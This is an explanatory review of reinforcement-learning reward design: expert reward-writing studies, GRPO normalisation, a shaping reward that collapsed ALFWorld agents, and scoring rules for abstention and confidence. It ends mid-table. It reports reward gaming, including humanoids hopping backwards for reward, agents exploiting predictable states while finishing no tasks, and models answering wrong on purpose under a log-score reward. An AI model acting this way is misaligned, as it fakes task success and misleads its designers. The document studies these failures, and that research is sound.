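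The retests also show that some rewards work with several learners. The first reward, which ranked highest in the original runs with γ = 0.99, did at least as well in the retests as the original winners for γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. But raising the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.25 reduced its result to 27 fed steps, compared with 38 for the winner at that learning rate.

So even when a reward's optimal policy solves the task, the reward can work well for one learning algorithm and badly for another. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. This would also make comparisons between algorithms fairer. If researchers tune a reward for one algorithm and then use it to test another, the second may do worse only because the reward doesn't suit it.

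These experiments cover a single small task, but there is similar evidence from another. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) examines LunarLander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. The best discount factor depended strongly on the weight of the distance reward, but the best learning rate hardly did.

### How experts write rewards

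Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly PhD students, design a reward for the hungry and thirsty agent. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The interface plotted the metric during training and let them watch the trained agent.

All the available algorithms could learn from the metric itself. It was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C in the earlier comparison, which came from this study. But 97 per cent of the participants added shaping, and they tried about four rewards each on average.

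To check whether a reward encoded the task, Booth and colleagues calculated its best policy, without any learning, and compared that policy's score on the metric with the score of the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, 14 passed, so 53 per cent of the experts had written a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one version of the grid.

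One of these rewards was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. An agent that stays at the water and drinks earns close to 0.5 per step. By a rough calculation that ignores discounting, an agent that travels between food and water averages about 0.6 per step if they are three steps apart, but only about 0.4 if they are nine steps apart. On the longer route, it has only a 39 per cent chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again. The reward therefore encodes the task only in the layout with the shorter route.

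What the participants said aloud as they worked suggests a cause. According to Booth and colleagues, 83 per cent judged how good each situation was and assigned numbers accordingly. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst, and so chose the reward [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1].

This ranks individual moments reasonably, but the algorithm adds the rewards up. An agent could collect 0.3 repeatedly by drinking, so the best policy was to stay at the water forever. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. As with the driving rewards, comparing the total rewards of a few example trajectories could reveal the fault. But in Booth and colleagues' separate survey of 24 practitioners, only two had evaluated their latest reward by scoring example trajectories,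 while 18 had watched the trained agent.

The widely quoted figure that 68 per cent of the experts overfitted their rewards refers to 15 of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfit if another reward the same person had tried produced at least four more fed steps per episode with at least one of three standard algorithms. When they averaged over the three algorithms instead, they counted 11 of 24. Neither test used the participant's own algorithm and settings, so neither shows directly that the final reward was better suited to that algorithm and those settings.

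Still, some losses were large. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 28 fed steps per episode with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave almost none. The submitted reward is roughly the earlier one multiplied by 100, and this learner evidently performed poorly with rewards that large.

### Non-experts, and help for designers

People without AI training may not be much worse at this than experts. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, participants had to write a goal (a list of facts to achieve) and a reward (a table of scores) that would each produce the behaviour shown.

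About 47 per cent of the rewards were correct, compared with 18 per cent of the goals. Many participants wrote goals that were impossible to achieve because they listed facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase. When Rani and colleagues changed the videos to highlight facts that stopped being true, five new participants got 73 per cent of the goals and 67 per cent of the rewards right. In another version, where people scored facts alone instead of facts and actions together, both figures were 67 per cent.

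Participants in the main study still found rewards harder to write than goals. They took about 149 seconds to write a reward, compared with 82 seconds for a goal, and rated the workload higher. The samples were small, and the tasks were deterministic, with no way for the agent to get stuck in a loop. The non-experts therefore never faced the problem that many of the experts ran into, where an agent can keep collecting a small reward instead of finishing the task.

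Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested a tool that makes designers consider the total reward of a trajectory. A person ranks several trajectories, and the tool ranks the same trajectories by their returns and measures the agreement with Kendall's tau. If two rankings of three trajectories differ on one of the three pairs, the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Eleven practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the hungry and thirsty agent. With the score, they chose rewards that trained good agents 41 per cent more often.

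The score does not depend on the learner. Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the score unchanged, so a reward and 100 times that reward would score the same, even if an algorithm could learn from only one of them. The score can show whether a reward specifies the task correctly, but a designer still has to train agents to find out whether they learn from it.

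Language models can now do much of this trial and error. Typically, a language model writes several rewards, the software trains an agent on each one, and the model revises the best. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot that had to press a button. Agents trained on them with the same algorithm succeeded between 0 and 89 per cent of the time. Such a system searches for an optimal reward in Singh and colleagues' sense, so the reward it finds may also depend on the learner it trains.

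The result of a reward search also depends on the metric used to choose the winner. On simulated humanoid tasks that required walking or crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward. Two of the researchers watched recordings of all nine and judged them unnatural. They then hand-wrote simple programs that earned about as much reward by making the humanoid hop facing backwards or rock in place.

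## Language-model agents: what group normalisation does to the reward

In the hungry and thirsty experiment, one participant multiplied a workable reward by about 100, and a neural-network learner learned almost nothing from it. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, the same multiplication has no effect, because GRPO rescales the rewards before using them. But the rescaling also makes the size of each update depend on how often the model succeeds at the task, and it can turn a tiny extra reward into the main signal the model learns from.

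### From rewards to weights

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, set out the algorithm, which the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024. For each task it takes four steps:

1. The model makes G separate attempts at the task, which form a group.
2. The grader gives each attempt a reward r.
3. The algorithm calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the group's rewards and gives each attempt the weight (r − μ)/σ, which researchers call its advantage.
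4. It adjusts the model so that every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt with a positive weight becomes more likely, and every token in an attempt with a negative weight becomes less likely. Larger weights cause larger adjustments.

Most versions also limit how far one update can go and penalise the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The table shows the weights under three different rewards.

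| Reward for failure / success | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| −1 / 1 | −0.5 | 0.866 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 / 100 | 25 | 43.3 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

All three rewards give identical updates. In general, if a designer replaces every reward r with a + br, where b is positive, the mean μ becomes a + bμ and the standard deviation σ becomes bσ. The weight is then (a + br − a − bμ)/(bσ), which is again (r − μ)/σ. The only exception is very small rewards, because software usually adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.

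Adding a constant to the reward was harmful in the maze but is harmless here, because each attempt receives the constant once, whatever its length. If the designer added it at every step, longer attempts would collect more of it and the weights would change.

GRPO also cancels any attempt to make one task count for more than another by paying more for it. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, show why a designer might want to do this. They study training for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. When training includes a penalty for drift, the best policy for pass@k is the same as for ordinary training in which a success on each task earns

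k(1 − p*)^(k−1)

where p* is the model's pass rate on that task under the best policy. With k = 4, a success earns about 2.9 on a task with a p* of 10 per cent and 0.004 on a task with a p* of 90 per cent. Dividing by σ would remove this multiplier, because it is the same for every attempt at a task. A designer using GRPO would have to apply it after the normalisation. Matrenok and colleagues also offer a version that varies the drift penalty between tasks instead, which is exactly equivalent for binary rewards but not for continuous ones.

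### How the pass rate sets the weights

When a reward has only two values, the weights depend only on p, the share of attempts in the group that succeed. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) gives the weight as √((1 − p)/p) for each success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for each failure.

| Successes out of 8 | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
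| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Rare successes therefore get large positive weights, and rare failures large negative ones. The same correct answer counts three times as much in a group with two successes as in a group with six.

We can use this to work out what GRPO maximises. Let g be the change in the model's parameters that makes a given attempt more likely, and let ∇p be the change that raises the pass rate. Two standard facts connect them. The average of r × g over all attempts equals ∇p when r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average of g alone is zero, because probabilities add up to 1 and the model can't make every attempt more likely at once. In a very large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the average update is

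average of (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)) × g = ∇p/√(p(1 − p))

With binary rewards and large groups, GRPO increases 2 arcsin √p instead of the pass rate p, because the slope of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Yao and colleagues give this result and credit it to an earlier paper on a method called REINFORCE-Ada.

For a single task, the pass rate p and 2 arcsin √p are both highest when the model always succeeds, so the best policy is the same. The two objectives can favour different policies when an update helps with one task and hurts another. Raising a pass rate from 0 to 10 per cent adds 0.64 to 2 arcsin √p, while raising one from 45 to 55 per cent adds only 0.20. Training on the plain pass rate would give the two improvements equal weight.

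Dividing by σ boosts GRPO's updates from very hard and very easy tasks, but they still tend to be smaller than those from tasks the model solves half the time. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) breaks the average update into two factors. One is the difference between the average g of correct attempts and the average g of incorrect ones. The other is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50 per cent and about 0.1 at 1 per cent. Without the division by σ, the second factor would be p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 to about 0.01 between the same pass rates.

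### Groups that give no signal

The calculation above assumes very large groups. In a real group, all the attempts may fail or all may succeed. Every reward then equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Rescaling the reward does not help, because the weights are zero whether all eight rewards are 0 or all eight are −100.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of a uniform group is

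p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts, the chance that all pass or all fail is about 0.8 per cent for a task with a pass rate of 50 per cent, 10 per cent for a pass rate of 25 per cent and 85 per cent for a pass rate of 2 per cent. With 64 attempts, the last figure falls to 27 per cent. These figures are consistent with the minimum pass rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees want.

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on grade-school maths problems, with a group of four attempts at each problem. In one run with 800 groups, all four attempts failed in 55 per cent of groups and all four succeeded in 14.5 per cent, so the model learned nothing from 69 per cent of them.

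If every problem had the model's starting pass rate of about 25 per cent, far fewer groups would be uniform, only 32 per cent. But problems differ in difficulty. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its average pass rate is 50 per cent, yet every group is uniform. Nie and colleagues prove that variation between problems can only raise the share of uniform groups above the figure for the average pass rate.

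Nie and colleagues then replaced GRPO's weights with fixed ones, +1 for every correct answer and −1 for every wrong one, without subtracting the mean or dividing by anything. When all four attempts fail, the model becomes less likely to repeat any of them. Since probabilities add up to 1, other answers become more likely, and they prove that on average this raises the probability of at least one success in the next group.

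| Weights | Accuracy, groups of 4 | Accuracy, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Group mean and standard deviation | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Fixed at +1 and −1 | 73.8% | 85.8% |

These are averages over seven training runs, except the result for fixed weights with groups of eight, which is an average over five. With groups of four, the worst run with fixed weights reached 64.6 per cent, more than twice what the best run with group weights reached. Doubling the group size to eight removed most of the difference.

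Whether failure earns −1 or 0 makes no difference under GRPO, but only because GRPO subtracts the mean. With fixed weights, the choice matters. If the algorithm used rewards of 0 and 1 directly as weights, groups of failures would again have no effect.

The size of the gap is harder to explain than its direction. Nie and colleagues calculate only a small difference in the average update at a pass rate of 25 per cent, from 1.4 times ∇p with group weights to 2 times ∇p with fixed weights. They argue that whether uniform groups contribute at all matters more. As evidence, they report that accuracy reached 45.9 per cent with another set of weights, which gave an average update of only about ∇p but let uniform groups contribute a little. The starting accuracy of 25.5 per cent is surprisingly low for a recent model on problems this easy, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to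 finish answers or put them in the right format. The gap could therefore be smaller in other settings.

### Choosing tasks by difficulty

A designer who keeps GRPO's weights can avoid uniform groups by choosing different tasks, which changes the environment but not the reward. Some training software discards uniform groups and samples more tasks until it has enough mixed groups, but it has already used compute to generate the discarded attempts.

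Mahrooghi and colleagues try to predict which questions will give mixed groups before the model attempts them. A small language model, the Selector, reads candidate questions and estimates the standard deviation of the rewards the main model would get on each. The main model usually trains on the question with the highest estimate, and occasionally on a random one. The Selector then learns from the main model's actual results, so its choices change as the main model improves.

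They tested the Selector on a collection of more than three million maths questions, with groups of 16 and five models of different sizes. With the Selector, the models needed 28 to 64 per cent fewer updates to match the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 52.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.3 per cent without the Selector. Both methods used eight processors, and the Selector occupied one of them, so the comparison accounts for the computation it uses. The details of the prediction matter. An earlier method that predicts the pass rate and picks questions near a target value failed to match ordinary GRPO's final accuracy on four of the five models.

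A pass rate also can't show whether the grader is right. In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) replaced the reward on half of a set of maths problems with a coin flip. The model then appeared to solve these corrupted problems half the time, whatever it answered. A method that picked problems with pass rates closest to 50 per cent therefore chose corrupted problems 82 per cent of the time at the start of training and 87 per cent after 100 steps. The model trained on its choices scored 15.2 per cent on held-out competition problems, compared with 37.2 per cent for a model trained on randomly chosen problems.

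Their own method compares the update from each candidate problem with the average update from a small set of trusted problems, and picks the candidates whose updates point in the most similar direction. It reached 44.4 per cent. It needs a trusted set that resembles the tasks the designer cares about, and about 65 per cent more computing than training without selection.

### Rewards with more than two values

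With a binary reward, a designer has nothing to tune within a group. With a third outcome, such as partial credit or "I don't know", the designer must choose the relative spacing of the three rewards, which GRPO doesn't cancel.

Suppose a group of four contains two wrong answers, one partly right answer and one right answer. The table shows what happens when the designer lowers the partial credit from 0.5 to 0.2.

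| Partial credit | Each wrong answer | Partly right answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.90 | +0.30 | +1.51 |
| 0.2 | −0.73 | −0.24 | +1.70 |

Training makes the partly right answer more likely if its reward is 0.5, but less likely if its reward is 0.2, even though 0.2 is still higher than the reward for a wrong answer. The weights on the other three answers also change, although their rewards stay the same.

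Group normalisation is a problem when the grader is noisy. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) study training in which a language model scores open-ended answers against a list of criteria. They had the grader score the same groups of answers twice. Where the two sets of scores disagreed, the weights on the answers shifted across the whole group, and sometimes the resulting updates went in opposing directions.

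GRPO can also favour the wrong behaviour when rewards have more than two values. Yang and colleagues prove that, with binary rewards, dividing by σ changes the size of the average update for a task but not its direction, and they give a counterexample for other rewards. In a simple example of our own, a model has two approaches to a task. The cautious one always earns 1, and the risky one earns 10 with a probability of 30 per cent and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3. In a group of two attempts with different rewards, the better attempt always has the weight +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference. When a group contains one attempt of each kind, the cautious one gets the higher reward 70 per cent of the time, so training on average favours it. If we subtract the mean but don't divide by σ, the rare reward of 10 counts for its full size, and training favours the risky approach.

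The reversal disappears in very large groups, where σ hardly varies between groups. In small groups, an unusually high reward raises σ and so reduces its own weight.

### Three rewards for a small search agent

Partial credit can be useful because it breaks ties. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions that require several linked facts, using a tool to search Wikipedia. They compared three rewards while keeping the tasks, prompts, search tool and training settings the same.

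- **Exact match** gives 1 if the answer matches the reference answer word for word, apart from details such as punctuation, and 0 otherwise.
- **F1** gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "physicist Marie Curie", two of its three words are right and it has included both words of the reference, so it scores 0.8.
- **F1 plus format** is the same, except that an answer with no words in common with the reference earns 0.1 if the attempt follows the required format.

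Training used groups of five. Suppose none of the five answers is an exact match, but two share some words with the reference and have F1 scores of 0.8 and 0.4. Under exact match, all five weights are zero. Under F1, the weights are +1.75 and +0.5 for those two answers and −0.75 for each of the other three, so the model can learn from the group.

Jayadas and colleagues did three training runs with each reward and tested the models on seven sets of questions, six of which were not used in training. The untrained model scored 9.2 per cent on exact match. The table shows each run's best exact-match score in the first 180 training steps and the share of attempts at the multi-step questions that ended without an answer.

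| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Ended without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 plus format | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% | 5.0% |
| F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% | 12.7% |
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 22.8% |

Exact match came last as a reward in every run, even though it was also the test metric. If the reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would have a 1 in 27 chance of coming last all three times, and the chance that any one of the three rewards would do so is 1 in 9. The evidence is therefore suggestive but not strong. The third run also continued to 310 steps, and by then exact match had risen to 31.8 per cent and overtaken F1 plus format, so it may only be slower to learn from.

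The likely explanation is that exact matches are rare for such a small model, so many groups contain only zeros. Jayadas and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they didn't record how much the rewards varied within groups. It fits the finding that exact match produced the smallest updates in all three runs. It also fits the unfinished attempts, because a wrong answer and no answer both earn 0 under exact match, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to finish unless another attempt succeeds. Attempts that finished after two searches were the most successful under all three rewards, and among these the model trained on exact match was slightly more accurate than the others.

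Jayadas and colleagues cite one study of a larger model in which F1 also beat exact match, and another in which F1 did worse because the model stopped giving answers. A larger group might reduce the disadvantage of exact match without any change to the reward, but they didn't test this.

### A shaping reward that looked safe

F1 breaks ties using something close to the designer's goal. A small extra reward term for something else will break ties too. Yao and colleagues warn about this with the penalty for drift, which some designers subtract from the reward before normalising. This changes the group's mean and standard deviation, and so changes what GRPO maximises. Yao and colleagues recommend normalising the grader's reward alone and adding the penalty afterwards. In their experiments, training collapsed when the penalty was part of the reward.

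*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studies the problem in much more detail, using a shaping reward. This July preprint by a single independent researcher covers 74 training runs, including controls. Wang registered predictions by publishing digital fingerprints of them before the runs finished. Most set-ups had only one run, and all the main experiments used Qwen3 models.

The main environment is ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The model has up to 50 steps to complete a task, and earns 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step it also predicts what it will observe next, such as where it will be and whether it will see any objects. A program compares the prediction with the actual observation and gives it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The shaping reward is

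λ(Φ now − Φ at the previous step)

where the coefficient λ is 0.1.

This looks like potential-based shaping, and the terms cancel in the same way, so the total over an attempt is at most 0.1 in either direction. But Φ depends on the model's own predictions, so the shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

Even so, the shaping reward can hardly change which policy has the highest return. It can add at most 0.2 to the difference in return between two policies, while each extra percentage point of success adds 0.1. If we ignore a small penalty for invalid actions, a policy whose success rate is more than 2 percentage points higher always has the higher return. Unlike the circling bicycle agent, a model that gives up on the task gets a lower return.

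### Why a smaller coefficient doesn't help

The danger arises when every attempt in a group fails, because the task reward is then the same for all of them and only the shaping reward differs. The table shows four failed attempts whose prediction scores rise by different amounts between the first step and the last.

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in prediction score | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
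| Reward with λ = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Reward with λ = 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 |
| GRPO weight, either λ | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Weight without division, λ = 0.1 | +0.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Weight without division, λ = 0.01 | +0.004 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 |

Reducing λ by a factor of ten reduces the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the weights stay the same. If s is an attempt's rise in prediction score, the attempt's weight is (λs − λ × mean of s)/(λ × standard deviation of s), and λ cancels. This holds as long as the shaping reward accounts for most of the variation within the group, but not if λ is so small that the penalty for invalid actions matters more.

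In a group with one success and three failures, the success has a weight of about +1.73. The best predictor in a group of failures has a weight of +1.41, so it counts almost as much as a model that completed the task. If we subtract the mean but don't divide by σ, the success has a weight of about +7.5 and the best predictor only +0.04.

Wang's software differs from this example only in that it treats each step as a separate item and normalises all the steps from the four attempts together, which can mean up to 200 numbers. The coefficient cancels in the same way, but the weights can be much larger. In groups of failures, Wang measured weights of 5 to 9 in either direction. The limit on an attempt's total shaping reward does not prevent this, because the algorithm compares the rewards of individual steps and never uses the total.

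### Collapse and recovery

In Wang's experiments, eleven runs kept both the prediction reward and the division by σ throughout, and all eleven collapsed. In ALFWorld, the models ended up predicting their next observation perfectly, using all 50 steps of each episode and completing no tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34 per cent at training step 25, began to decline at around step 45 and reached zero at step 85.

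Wang explains the collapse as a feedback loop. The weights in groups of failures favour predictable situations, so training steers the model towards them and it completes fewer tasks. More groups then consist entirely of failures, and the shaping reward determines even more of the updates. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle: if the brain tries to minimise surprise, as some theories hold, why doesn't an animal stay in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens?

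Changing λ made no difference. With λ at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, the largest weights were between 7.2 and 9.1, with no trend, and the final success rates were all 0 or 1 per cent. Wang had also predicted that smaller models would collapse earlier and the largest one last, but the 8-billion-parameter model reached zero at step 65, before the 4-billion-parameter one.

Wang removed one ingredient at a time to find the cause. The table gives the trained 4-billion-parameter model's success rates on 140 games, with one run per row. The margins of error are about eight percentage points, not counting differences between runs.

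| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Subtract mean, divide by σ | 42.9% |
| Yes | Subtract mean, divide by σ | 0.7% |
| Yes | Same, but ignore groups of failures | 40.7% |
| Yes | Subtract mean only | 52.9% |
| No | Subtract mean only | 57.9% |

The collapse occurs only when the prediction reward, the division and the groups of failures are all present. Even when the prediction reward was harmless, the model did at least as well without it in this comparison.

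The division must be removed before the model collapses. When Wang removed it from a collapsed model and continued training, the model still completed no tasks at any of the next 11 checks. Fading out the prediction reward slowly didn't prevent the collapse, but fading it out quickly while the model was still improving did, and that model finished at around 40 per cent.

The collapse also seems to require a reward that the model can learn to control. When Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers that varied by the same amount, success during training fell to 23 per cent, about half the normal level, rather than to zero. With the original prediction reward, training also collapsed under another algorithm that divides by a group's standard deviation, but not under three that don't.

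Results were similar in WebShop, a simulated online shop where attempts earn a score between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase matches a request. With the prediction reward, the success rate fell from 60 to 1 per cent in a small version of the shop and from 29 to 0.5 per cent in a large one. Removing the division restored it to 59 per cent in the small version. Groups made up entirely of zeros don't form in WebShop, because the scores are continuous, but Wang argues that the task scores within groups were still similar enough for the prediction reward to dominate.

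These controls are strong evidence that the division caused the collapse in this software. The algebra also applies to ordinary GRPO, but the experiments don't show how severe the effect would be when the software normalises four totals instead of up to 200 steps.

### The placebo predictions

Wang also gave the model the same information without using the reward, by training it after each step to imitate the correct prediction as text. The task reward and its normalisation did not change. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 68.6, 57.9 and 52.1 per cent of games in three runs, compared with 42.9, 40.7 and 48.6 per cent in matching runs without the extra text.

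Training a model to predict its environment may improve its actions for reasons other than learning to predict correctly. Wang tested this by replacing the correct predictions with placebos. Correct predictions shuffled between situations, so that they no longer matched what the model saw, gave 81.4 per cent in the first run and 67.9 per cent in the second. Random vocabulary gave 87.1 per cent in the only run with the full 140-game test. Training twice on the same attempts, with no extra text, gave 48.6 per cent, so extra computing alone doesn't account for the gain.

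The correct predictions were therefore no more useful than nonsense. Wang suggests that the extra training on text acts as a regulariser, which keeps the model from settling too quickly into narrow habits, but the experiments don't establish how. The gain is also uncertain outside ALFWorld. In the small version of WebShop, one run with the correct predictions finished 3 points above its baseline and another 14 points below.

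The 8-billion-parameter model was less stable. Of three runs with the correct predictions as text, two collapsed to zero, although neither used the prediction reward, and the third reached 85 per cent. A single run with shuffled predictions reached 79 per cent. A run with the correct predictions at half the weight also avoided collapse, using the same random seed as one of the collapsed runs. Unlike λ, this weight does not pass through GRPO's normalisation, so lowering it makes the update smaller.

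## Rewarding "I don't know": changing the score and keeping the questions

A designer can change what a language model learns by scoring "I don't know" differently from both correct and wrong answers. This works even with GRPO, which cancels the scale of a reward but not the relative spacing of the three scores. Most graders give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random is right about once in 365 attempts, so guessing earns about 1/365 on average, while abstaining earns 0.

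If one of a finite number of possible answers is correct, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. The model must give at least one of those answers a probability above zero, and that answer then has a positive expected score, while abstaining always earns 0.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade responses from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, an abstention may get 3 or 4, less than the 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors. Telling a model not to guess may not stop it from guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

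### A penalty that sets the threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model's best answer is correct with probability p, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A designer who wants the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t should therefore set the penalty λ to t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and answering earns 4p − 3 on average, which is positive when p is above 0.75. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

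| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| 70% | +0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

The derivation uses nothing about the questions except p, so a penalty of 3 sets the same threshold for history as for arithmetic, regardless of the number of possible answers or the share of hard questions. It assumes that the model can estimate how likely it is to be right.

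A designer who dislikes negative scores can give partial credit for abstaining instead. Adding 3 to each score and dividing by 4 changes the score for a correct answer from +1 to 1, for abstaining from 0 to 0.75, and for a wrong answer from −3 to 0. Each question receives exactly one score, so rescaling doesn't change which choice is best.

Kalai and colleagues also want the prompt to state the threshold and the penalty, which changes the instructions as well as the reward. A single model can then score best under every penalty. Without this information, a model that guesses more often does better under small penalties, and one that says "I don't know" more often does better under large ones.

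### Paying for an honest confidence

A threshold only teaches a model which side of it an answer falls on. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model answer every question and also state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence:

- a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)²;
- a wrong answer earns −q².

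If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true probability of success. Its average reward is then p², which rises with p, so it should also pick the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty.

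The squared error is called the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

This reward is a weighted average of threshold tests like those above. Stating a confidence c amounts to answering in every test whose threshold is below c and abstaining in the rest. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that any non-negative weighting of the thresholds gives a reward that never favours a worse answer or a dishonest confidence, provided the total stays finite. Weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t) gives the reward of Damani and colleagues. A correct answer then gains 2(1 − t) for every t from 0 to c, for a total of 2c − c², or 1 − (1 − c)². A wrong answer loses 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) = 2t over the same range, for a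 total of c².

### Wrong on purpose

Rewarding only honest confidence can encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. If the reward contains only the squared error, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average. That is −0.25 for an answer with an even chance of being right, but 0, the highest possible reward, for an answer that is certainly wrong and given with a confidence of 0.

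Adding 1 for a correct answer removes this incentive for the squared error, but not for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper. With it, a correct answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong answer ln(1 − q), so an honest model earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.5, an honest attempt earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with confidence 0 earns ln 1 = 0, which is higher than the average for an honest attempt whenever p is below about 0.65.

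The logarithm causes this because it has no lower limit. Tan and colleagues show that a reward needs only one more property if it already makes honesty best and gives more for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones. A right answer given with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer given with the same confidence. With the squared error, both earn 0. With the logarithm, the right answer's reward falls without limit as q approaches 0, so no fixed bonus for correctness is large enough. The squared error also fails if its weight exceeds the bonus for a correct answer.

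Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with five options of unknown probability. The model saw between zero and five past draws and had to either predict the next one or give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Qwen2.5-7B predicted 34.4 per cent of draws correctly when trained with the squared error. With the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy fell to 0.

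They saw no such collapse when they used the logarithmic score on ordinary factual questions. Tan and colleagues report that on practical datasets, models sometimes answer wrongly on purpose when the reward permits it, but only on some questions. The algebra shows that the incentive exists, but whether a model learns to follow it depends on how uncertain it is about the questions, and probably on how easily it can produce an answer that is certain to be wrong.

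### What the calibrated reward did in training

Damani and colleagues ran their main experiments on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of these questions with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

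The main measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group. A model that always claims certainty and is right 63 per cent of the time has an error of 0.37.

| Training reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | Six other datasets: calibration error |
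|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
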